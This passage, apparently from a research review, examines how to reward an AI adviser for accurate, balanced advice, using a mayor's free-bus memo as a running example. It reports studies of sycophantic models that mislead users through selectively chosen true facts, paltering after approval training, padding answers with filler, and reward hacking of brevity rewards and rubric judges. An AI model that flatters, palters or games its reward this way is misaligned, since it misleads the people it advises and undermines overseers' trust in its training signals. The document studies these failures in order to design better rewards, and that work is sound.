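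One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified it for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%. When Xu separately asked two of the newer models whether the evidence was two-sided, they said it was in about two-thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. Their verdicts therefore often left out a conflict they could detect. These rates rely on the dataset's own labels, and Xu attempted an independent check of those labels but did not complete it.

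### The forecast

To check the claim "the city can afford another year of free fares", a verifier could confirm last year's cost, the size of the city's reserves and any money the council has already set aside. It can't confirm next year's tax revenue or whether a bridge will need urgent repairs.

The forecast also depends on the second year costing about as much as the first. If the bus operator's contract becomes more expensive in March, the $4 million figure is still correct, but the conclusion may be wrong. A verifier can check the stated figure without examining this assumption.

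If the extractor drops forecasts, the reward doesn't penalize reckless ones. If the verifier marks all forecasts unsupported, the reward penalizes "the city can probably afford it" as much as "the city can certainly afford it", so the model gains nothing by expressing the right amount of doubt. If the verifier accepts a matching projection from the city treasurer as support, it has confirmed only that the treasurer expects the same thing. That may be useful evidence, but the treasurer works for the mayor and may not be impartial.

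### The weighing

"The benefit is worth the cost" combines arithmetic with value judgments. Suppose the adviser had written that free fares produced two million extra trips, each worth $2 to the rider, so the benefit matched the $4 million cost. A verifier could look up the number of trips and redo the multiplication.

Software is good at checking arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data and passes them to a program that tests them logically. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92.

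No source can settle how much a low-income rider's trip should count compared with a tourist's, or whether $4 million would do more good in schools. The answers depend on what the mayor and the voters want.

A reward for factual precision also discourages the adviser from showing the calculation. An extra claim needs a 67% chance of support to raise the memo's precision term, and the estimate of $2 a trip would probably fall short because few sources would state it for this city. The sentence "the benefit is worth the cost" can't lower the precision term if the extractor drops it. Training could therefore favour a memo that states this conclusion without the calculation, leaving the mayor nothing to examine. If the extractor keeps the sentence and the verifier accepts any source that makes the same judgement, a campaign group's leaflet could be enough to earn the adviser full credit for it.

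### The recommendation

If the memo's last sentence were changed to "The city should end the pilot" and nothing else changed, the mayor would get the opposite advice. Under strict extraction, four of five factual claims would still be supported, and the two factual terms of the reward would still add up to 0.683.

The relevance point could then determine which recommendation training reinforces. Suppose the model samples four memos with the same facts, two for extending the pilot and two for ending it, and the judge awards the point only to the two that agree with the mayor. Those two score 0.783 and the others 0.683, a difference due entirely to agreement. Standard GRPO would give the higher-scoring memos an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as it would if two were accurate and two weren't.

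A judge model may not share the preference for agreement that Shapira and colleagues found in reward models, but a developer would need to check.

A verifier could check that the council has the power to extend the pilot, that the deadline hasn't passed, and that the advice doesn't contradict the memo's own figures. It can't confirm that the council should extend the pilot. If it marks all recommendations unsupported, a memo that recommends nothing scores highest, as under the loose extraction rule. If it searches for sources that agree, the recommendation with more published supporters scores higher. That gives bus users' groups, which publish reports, an advantage over people who walk to work, who mostly don't.

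### Choosing among true facts

Suppose the city's records contain ten relevant facts, five in favour of extending the pilot and five against. A memo with room for five of them could contain any of 252 combinations. All would have a factual precision of 100%, including the memo with only the facts in favour and the one with only the facts against.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied what such choices could do to a user's beliefs. They simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who must decide between a true belief and a false one. The user starts undecided, and each round has four steps:

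1. The user states one of the two beliefs. A user who is 70% sure of a belief states it 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately sees two facts. Each has a 40% chance of being misleading, meaning that it is true but points towards the false belief.
3. The bot reports one of them.
4. The user updates their confidence by the rules of probability, assuming that the bot picked the fact at random.

An impartial bot picks a fact at random, so it reports a misleading one 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot restricted to the truth picks the fact that best fits what the user has just said. If the user has stated the false belief, the bot can report a misleading fact whenever at least one of the two facts is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

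| Bot | Misleading fact after the user states the false belief | Misleading fact after the user states the true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic but truthful | 64% | 16% |

For an undecided user these average 40%, the same as with the impartial bot. A user who leans towards the false belief states it more often, and so hears more misleading facts than the impartial bot would give. With a bot that flatters every time, misleading facts outnumber accurate ones on average once the user is about 71% sure of the false belief.

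Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief. Each misleading fact multiplies the odds of that belief by 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones. This hardly ever happened with an impartial bot, but it happened significantly more often with the truthful but sycophantic one, even when that bot flattered the user in only a tenth of its replies.

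Calculating from the same settings, if the conversation could go on forever, an impartial bot would lead the user to that point less than 1% of the time, and a truthful bot that always flattered would do so about 15% of the time. When the researchers also let a constant flatterer invent facts, half of the simulated users ended up there. Keeping to the truth therefore removes most of the danger in this model but leaves a substantial part of it.

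In a second version, the user knows that the bot may flatter and tries to work out how often. This warning made false certainty much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial bot when the truthful bot flattered in at least a fifth of its replies. Among warned users, the truthful flatterer caused more false certainty than the one that invented facts. The researchers suggest that flattery is harder to detect when the bot selects true facts than when it makes facts up.

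These results come from a simulation with no human participants. The simulated user has no other source of information, while a mayor has staff, newspapers and political opponents. But a real adviser has more than two facts to choose from. If it had ten, each with the same 40% chance of being misleading, it could find at least one misleading fact 99% of the time.

### An experiment with people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people think of something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence.

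The researchers varied how the chatbot, a version of GPT-5.1, chose the next sequence. For a participant who guessed "increases by two", a confirming sequence might be 8, 10, 12 and a disconfirming one 2, 8, 14. Both sequences fit the real rule, so neither gives them false information.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
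| No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident, but very few found the rule. Their results were statistically equivalent to those of people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guess. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often and became much less confident. In a fifth group, whose chatbot praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule.

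The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. Only the random sequences clearly helped, so an adviser that gives the mayor a fair sample of the city's records might do more good than one that deliberately argues against the mayor.

A number puzzle that took about five minutes and paid $1.10 is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences). A mayor might defend a policy more stubbornly than a guess about even numbers, or might have advisers who insist on showing both sides. But the experiment shows that selection alone can raise people's confidence without bringing them closer to the answer, which the simulation could only suggest.

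### True statements that add up to a falsehood

The order of true statements can also mislead. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes. A language model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in which the events happen in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

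The researchers measured how well automatic evaluators could tell accurate summaries from rearranged ones. A score of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Evaluator | Average score |
|---|---|
| FActScore, which checks single facts | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, which checks single sentences | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, which checks facts and their order | 65.3 |

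FActScore used the same GPT-4o-mini model, so splitting the text into facts removed the information the model needed. DoveScore, the researchers' own method, restores some of it by multiplying the share of correct events by a score for their order. Suppose fuel prices rose in January, bus ridership began to climb in February and the free-bus pilot started in March. A memo that put the pilot first, then fuel prices, then ridership would reverse two of the three pairs of events. FActScore would give it 100% and DoveScore 33%.

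DoveScore is still not very good. It beat the whole-text reader by one point, and it did slightly worse than the best of the other models on the subtlest rearrangements. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, and the test consists of machine-written summaries of fiction. Order is the easy part of the problem because a source can confirm it. The bus memo puts its events in the right order but may still be wrong about the cause.

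*SoK* notes that splitting a text into statements can preserve the truth of each one but lose what they imply together. The survey found no criterion that guarantees even that each statement's truth is preserved. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that better logic won't solve this, because a claim can follow validly from true premises and still mislead the reader.

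### Detecting what an answer leaves out

Human fact-checkers have long dealt with omissions. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates a statement "true" only if nothing significant is missing and uses "half true" for statements that leave out important details, according to the scale in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). Automated checks don't always follow this rule. In *Fact-check?* (2026), one AI checker is instructed not to judge a claim untrue for missing context if its main assertion holds. If "Ridership rose by 18%" is accurate but leaves out important details, PolitiFact might rate it half true, while this checker would rate it true.

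Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a system called TRACER to find half-truths. Applied to the memo's sentence about ridership, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Sort the evidence.** A model separates what the sentence mentions from what it leaves out.
2. **Infer the message.** Another model works out what the reader will conclude, perhaps that free buses are taking cars off the road.
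3. **List the assumptions.** The message assumes that many of the new riders used to drive.
4. **Test them.** The model asks whether the message would survive if an assumption were false, then looks for omitted evidence about the important ones.
5. **Reconsider the verdict.** The passenger survey contradicts the assumption, so "true" becomes "half true".

In one example, a politician says that utility bills are higher "under the Obama economy". Bills had gone up, but electricity prices had risen faster under the previous president, which undermines the implication that Obama was to blame.

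With TRACER, a strong fact-checking system caught 67% of the half-truths in a set of 2,000 political claims from 2020 to 2025, up from 38% without it. But only 55% of the claims labelled half true were half true. A reward based on these verdicts would often penalize an adviser for a harmless omission, and the adviser might respond by mentioning everything.

The test also took its evidence from PolitiFact's own articles, so a journalist had already found the missing context. A developer wouldn't have that advantage. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) gets closer to the real task by comparing a news article with other coverage of the same events to find missing background, causes or consequences. That works for a strike that several newspapers have reported, but it wouldn't find an unpublished survey of bus passengers.

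TRACER's instructions for inferring the message also exclude anything like "people should do something", because something that hasn't happened yet can't be checked. So although TRACER is built to find hidden messages, it leaves out the recommendation, which is often the main message of an advisory answer.

### Flattery where no fact is at stake

A model can flatter a user without making any factual claims. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test for ways that replies protect the user's self-image. They gave eight language models 3,027 personal questions without clear right answers and compared the models' replies with replies written by people.

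| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Offers emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect or hedged language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping, not a change to the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

In one case, someone who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. A human replied that the fear was a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming less afraid. A fact check might find nothing wrong with those strategies, because GPT-4o's mistake was accepting the goal of becoming more fearless.

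The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the top-rated reply said they had. On average, the models sided with the poster in 42% of these cases. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging in a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

ELEPHANT probably overstates the problem in some respects. *FIGS* (2026) criticises it for treating warmth as sycophancy and shows that deliberately cold replies can pass. Sympathy is often the right response to someone in distress. People also accepted the user's framing 60% of the time. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a later version that covers validation, indirectness, framing and moral judgement. The original test used models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them.

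Framing matters most for an adviser like the mayor's. The mayor asked whether to extend the pilot, so the memo covers only that option, although cheaper fares for low-income riders might achieve more at lower cost. *DLawBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in legal advice. Some memos covered the client's facts well but kept the client's version of disputed points, then used real legal knowledge to argue from it. The benchmark could detect this by comparing the client's story with a court's record of the dispute, but there is no such record for the mayor's question.

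*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports a similar division in models' written reasoning. Sycophantic reasoning sometimes contained invented facts or faulty calculations on questions with a right answer, which a verifier could catch, but on subjective questions it was mainly one-sided.

### How much flattery would fact checks remove?

The best reply is that many flattering answers contain false statements, which fact checks would penalize. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what the shopping assistants described at the start said about the feature the customer wanted. When the cheapest product lacked the feature, a Llama model claimed the product had it 12% of the time before training on approval and 68% afterward. When the model lacked that information, the rate rose from 21% to 85%. A verifier with the product data would contradict the first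 kind of claim but leave the second unsettled.

False agreement also does harm in more complicated work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine learning programs with two chatbots, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet 71% noticed no difference. The misconceptions were about errors the researchers had planted in the programs, so a fact check could have caught the false agreement that most of the students missed.

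But the shopping experiment also shows that paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, might replace false claims. A salesperson might mention an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks. Before approval training, an answer with paltering lowered the value of the customer's choice by 0.49 points on the scale from −1 to 1, about as much as one with unverified claims (0.58). Afterward, paltering lowered it by 0.89 points and unverified claims by 0.53. If a developer added fact checks to a reward that still included approval, false claims would lower the reward and paltering would not, so the model would clearly have an incentive to shift from false claims to paltering. Nobody tested this, and the models in the shopping experiment were small.

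Penalizing paltering directly would be difficult. When the researchers asked people to label paltering and similar faults, the labelers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (0.03 to 0.18).

There doesn't seem to be any published test of whether training on claim-level fact checks makes a model agree less with its users. The nearest evidence, from attempts to reduce sycophancy directly, is mixed. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) notes that a model that stops agreeing with a false belief may just become uncertain instead of returning to the right answer. It also cites work in which training to reduce sycophancy made models worse at using correct information from the user.

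Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a reason for this. They found that models defer to users partly through the same internal components that let them revise an answer when they receive new information. An adviser needs to be able to make such revisions. If the mayor mentions that the bus operator has just raised its price, the adviser should change the memo.

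To test how training on fact checks affects advice, a developer could give the adviser the same city records and the same question before and after training, asked once by a mayor who favours the pilot and once by a mayor who opposes it. The test should separately record how many false claims each memo contains, which relevant facts it mentions, and what it recommends. Fact checks directly reward only a reduction in false claims. If the trained adviser told one mayor about the 18% rise and the other about the passenger survey, every claim in both memos could still be true.

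## Combining fact checks with rewards for judgement

Fact checks can't distinguish a good recommendation from a bad one, so a developer who wants better judgement needs other signals and a way to combine them with the fact checks. One way is to add the scores, as the three-part reward does with its relevance point. The other is to reward an answer for its judgement only if it meets a standard of accuracy.

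### Adding scores or setting a condition

An adviser could rewrite the bus memo in two ways. The padded memo drops the false claim about City B and adds ten filler claims, so the verifier supports all 14 of its factual claims. It still attributes the whole rise in ridership to free fares, leaves out the passenger survey and recommends an extension. The reasoned memo keeps the false claim about City B, but it reports that most new riders used to walk, discusses other possible causes of the rise, and explains that the case for an extension depends on whether the mayor wants more riders or fewer cars. The verifier has the survey this time, so it supports five of this memo's six factual claims. A judge might give the padded memo 0.2 out of 1 for judgement and the reasoned memo 0.9.

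| Rule | Padded memo | Reasoned memo |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 point per supported claim and up to 10 points for judgement | 16 | 14 |
| Add 90% of factual precision to 10% of judgement | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Add half of each | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Count judgement only if no claim is false | 0.20 | 0 |
| Multiply judgement by factual precision | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Halve judgement for each false claim | 0.20 | 0.45 |

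Under the first rule, the padded memo's ten pieces of filler earn it a higher score than the memo with better judgement. Under the next two, the padded memo scores higher only if factual precision gets more than about 81% of the total weight.

The strict condition also gives the padded memo a higher score, because one mistake about City B cancels everything else in the reasoned memo. This does less harm in training than it appears to, since a reasoned memo without the mistake would score 0.9 and training would favour it whenever the model wrote one. Multiplying the score by factual precision penalises the mistake less, but adding ten true filler claims would raise the reasoned memo's score from 0.75 to 0.84. Halving the score for each false claim removes the incentive to add filler, though the size of the penalty is arbitrary.

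Choosing the weights carefully may not stop a model from pursuing one reward at the expense of another. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with one reward for a right answer and another for an answer under 200 tokens. Trained on correctness alone, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters solved 63% of test problems at least once in four attempts. With the two rewards added equally, it solved 22% and its answers averaged nine tokens. With brevity given only a tenth of the weight, it solved 21%. When brevity counted only if the answer was right, the model solved 58% and its answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone.

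The small weight failed partly because of how GRPO compares answers. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, a short one scores 0.1 and a long one scores 0. GRPO then divides by the spread of the scores, so this gap counts as much as a gap between 1 and 0. The researchers also prove, for a simplified case with two yes-or-no rewards, that treating both alike pushes a model towards the one it can earn more reliably.

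An adviser can probably earn the reward for accurate facts more easily than the reward for good judgement. In the maths experiments the condition was the harder task, so those results don't show that making accuracy the condition would protect judgement. Li, Woo and colleagues' rule also gives a correct answer half the reward regardless of anything else, so the padded memo would score 0.6. An adviser should earn nothing for accuracy alone, as in the last three rows of the table.

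RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, uses a reward of this kind for its AI search. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, multiply a usefulness score by a factor that combines factual grounding, basic quality and correct format:

reward = (product of (sᵢ + δ) / (1 + δ))^(1/m) × usefulness

Each of the m basic scores, sᵢ, runs from 0 to 1, and the small number δ keeps training stable when one of them is close to 0. This makes the condition fairly soft, because with three basic scores and δ at 0.01, an answer that fails one completely still keeps 21% of its usefulness score. In a live test, 2.81% fewer users had to search again than with the previous system, but the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the multiplication.

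### Expert-written rubrics

A rubric for the mayor's question might reward a memo for considering other causes of the rise and for stating which goal its recommendation serves. In training, a model acts as the judge. *Dr.Credit* (2026) instructs its judge that an answer meets a criterion about reasoning only if it makes the required comparison or draws the required conclusion, and that sounding coherent isn't enough.

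The best evidence on training with rubrics comes from medicine, and it is discouraging. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports two scores for a small Qwen3 model on HealthBench. Coverage uses detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right, using criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training.

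| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| All criteria in one rewritten group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

The model trained on added points wrote more than 10,000 characters when told only that a baby had a fever. It failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

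The researchers attribute the loss to adding up the criteria, because a reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as the right decision about urgent care. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. But every trained model in the table still scored at least 17 points below the untrained one, including the model in the last row, whose reward didn't let other criteria make up for a missed one. This suggests that adding is only part of the problem, although that model had less to learn from, since in about two-thirds of its groups of answers, every answer received the same reward. The effect also varies by field, and in writing tasks, adding up the criteria raised appropriateness by 16 points.

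The content of the criteria also matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. After training on medical questions, strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, and rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less relevant and less accurate. An adviser trained on a rubric therefore still needs fact checks.

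Weak judges make the problem worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training, the share of newly earned credit that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to accept a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, if the mayor's rubric required a memo to cover who the new riders were and what this means for traffic, a weak judge might give full credit to a memo that covered only the riders.

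*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step to discourage stock answers. When Li, Woo and colleagues tried this method with three rewards, the model still exploited the two easy ones and got much worse at maths.

A developer can look for such problems before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. With added points, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about the same size of change as rewording an answer. A developer could run the same test on a good bus memo by deleting the survey finding, or reversing the recommendation, and checking whether the reward falls.

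### Lists of required facts

A list of required facts penalizes omissions, which fact checks can't do. Before the adviser answers, someone uses the city's records to list what a good memo must contain, perhaps the first-year cost, the rise in ridership, how the new riders used to travel and next year's contract price. The reward is the share of these that the memo states correctly. The original bus memo would score 50%. Adding the survey finding would raise that to 75%, while filler wouldn't change it. Reinforced informativeness optimization, a method presented at the ACL language technology conference in 2026, relies on this kind of reward.

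In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, described earlier, rewarding coverage of a checklist made answers much more useful but slightly less accurate. The reward is a weighted average of coverage and two measures of accuracy, so a model can make up for a missing fact by being more accurate elsewhere. On a list of ten equally weighted facts, leaving out the survey would lower the coverage score by only a tenth. It would be better to mark the few facts that could change the decision and penalise leaving one out as heavily as making a false claim.

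The adviser could also mention a required fact without using it: "Most of the new riders used to walk. The city should extend the pilot." And if the mayor's office wrote the list of required facts, it might have left out the survey.

### Checking that the conclusion follows

An inference check tests whether a conclusion follows from the facts given for it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) scores each derived claim by how reliably it follows from the claims before it, and distinguishes between false claims and claims that don't follow. For example, "Free fares caused the rise" doesn't follow from the date free fares started and an 18% increase, although it may be true.

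In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used a similar check as a reward. Their models wrote out their reasoning on a puzzle and then gave an answer. A program deleted the answer from the reasoning, and a second model tried to work out the answer from what remained, once with the puzzle and once without it. The reasoning earned a point if both attempts gave the same answer. When training rewarded only correct solutions, this score fell on 17 of 40 types of puzzle. Adding the check to the reward raised the score and left accuracy about the same. So adding rewards isn't always harmful, perhaps because clear reasoning conflicts less with right answers than extreme brevity does.

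For the bus memo, a second model would assess what the facts support without seeing the recommendation. Given only the date, cost and ridership, it should conclude that they don't settle the question. Unlike a puzzle with one right answer, the same facts could lead two sensible advisers to different recommendations. A recommendation should therefore pass the check if it is reasonable given the facts, even if others would be too.

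In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) had experts compare the logic of research reports, including whether each report explained how its evidence led to its conclusions. Sixteen general-purpose models, acting as judges, picked the same report as the experts 34% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the questions. A model trained for the task did so 73% to 75% of the time. Extra length often swayed the general-purpose judges even when the logic was the same. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was relatively poor at noticing missing steps in an argument, and the researchers think this is because it filled them in itself.

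Verifying a causal claim takes more than finding a chain of steps from cause to effect. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gives rules under which evidence supports a causal claim if it connects the cause to the effect through intermediate steps. The memo's claim that free fares caused the rise in ridership might pass, because free fares make trips cheaper and cheaper trips attract riders. But these steps show only that free fares can raise ridership, not that they caused this particular rise.

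A developer could test the checker on deliberately bad arguments. *When Verification Fails* (2026) contains instructions for writing false claims in which every observation is correct and the error is in how the observations fit together. Even a perfect checker would accept a conclusion that follows from one-sided facts.

### Comparing answers to users with opposite views

The test suggested earlier, which asks the same question on behalf of a mayor who favours the pilot and one who opposes it, could also supply a reward. A program would score how closely the two memos agree on the facts, the cause and the recommendation. If one memo gives the cost and the 18% rise, and the other the cost and the survey finding, they share one fact out of three and score 33%.

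*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites tests in which research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debate questions. These results are a reason to make such comparisons, but no published experiment seems to use them as a training reward for advice.

Such a reward would have a weakness, because two bad memos can agree perfectly. An adviser that always recommended an extension, or never recommended anything, would get full marks. The reward should therefore penalise inconsistency without giving points for consistency.

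The adviser might also learn to ignore everything the mayor says. To avoid this, the two requests should differ only in the mayor's opinion, since a mayor who wants more riders and a mayor who wants fewer cars may need different advice. A third request could mention that the bus operator has raised its price, to check that the adviser still responds to new facts.

### Scoring forecasts

"The city can afford another year" is too vague to score, but the adviser could give an 80% chance that the second year will cost less than $4.5 million. Under the squared-error rule described earlier, this forecast would lose 0.04 points if it came true and 0.64 if it didn't, so over many forecasts the adviser loses the fewest points by stating its real confidence. The models in *FutureWorld* improved with rewards based on real events, but their questions resolved within a day. The cost forecast would take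 a year to resolve, and if the city ended the pilot, it could never be scored. An adviser that chose its own forecasts could also pick easy ones, so the developer should set the questions. An accurate cost forecast still wouldn't show that the extension was worth it.

### Does this bring approval back?

A sceptic could object that rubrics and model judges still reward human approval. Rubrics record what experts like, and the models that apply them have usually been trained on human ratings. The usefulness score that Wu, Zhou and colleagues describe is openly designed to increase user engagement.

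The best reply is that criteria fixed in advance don't depend on what the user wants to hear. A requirement to say who the new riders were applies whether the mayor loves or hates the pilot. This works only if the judge doesn't know the mayor's opinion, so the developer should remove it from the question before grading.

This addresses the worry about flattering the user, but the model can still learn to please the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that developers write fixed rubrics without guarding against reward hacking, and that rubrics revised during training respond only to behaviour the model has already shown. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors but keeps the original requirements. That seems a sensible compromise, as long as nobody revises the criteria because users disliked the advice.

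Fixed criteria also reflect the values of the people who write them. A panel of transport planners might give points for expanding public transport, and every mayor would then get advice that favours it. Outsiders can object to this bias more easily than to one in a reward model trained on users' ratings, because they can read the criteria.

### Assigning the memo's claims to signals

A developer could combine these signals as follows, though the whole combination is untested:

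1. People who don't know the mayor's opinion write the list of required facts and a short rubric. They mark the facts that could change the decision, including the survey finding.
2. A judge that can't see the mayor's opinion gives one overall score for judgement, using the rubric and the inference check. In the medical experiments, a single overall score worked about as well as any other way of combining the criteria.
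3. The verifier checks the factual claims. Each false claim halves the judgement score, and so does each marked fact that the memo leaves out. If the evidence doesn't settle a claim that the recommendation relies on, a person looks at it.
4. On a sample of questions, the developer compares answers to users with opposite views and halves the score if the marked facts or the recommendation change with the user's opinion.
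5. Before training, the developer edits some good memos to see whether the reward moves in the right direction. During training, people compare new memos with the original model's, without using the rubric.

| Part of the memo | Signal | Left to human review |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Fact check | – |
| First-year cost | Fact check against the city's accounts | – |
| 18% rise in ridership | Fact check | Whether the city changed how it counts riders |
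| City A ended its scheme | Fact check | – |
| City B ended its scheme | Fact check | – |
| Free fares caused the rise | Inference check, and a rubric criterion on other causes | Cases where good studies disagree |
| The city can afford another year | Inference check now, forecast score later | Whether the budget assumptions are realistic |
| The benefit is worth the cost | Check of the arithmetic, and a rubric criterion that asks for the calculation | How much each benefit should count |
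| The city should extend the pilot | Inference check and opposite-view comparison | The choice between reasonable options |
| Survey finding left out | List of required facts | Important facts that nobody listed |

Under these rules, the original memo would keep a quarter of its judgement score, because it makes one false claim and leaves out one marked fact. Deleting the claim about City B would double the score, and adding the survey finding would double it again. Adding ten filler claims would not raise the score unless the judge favoured longer memos.
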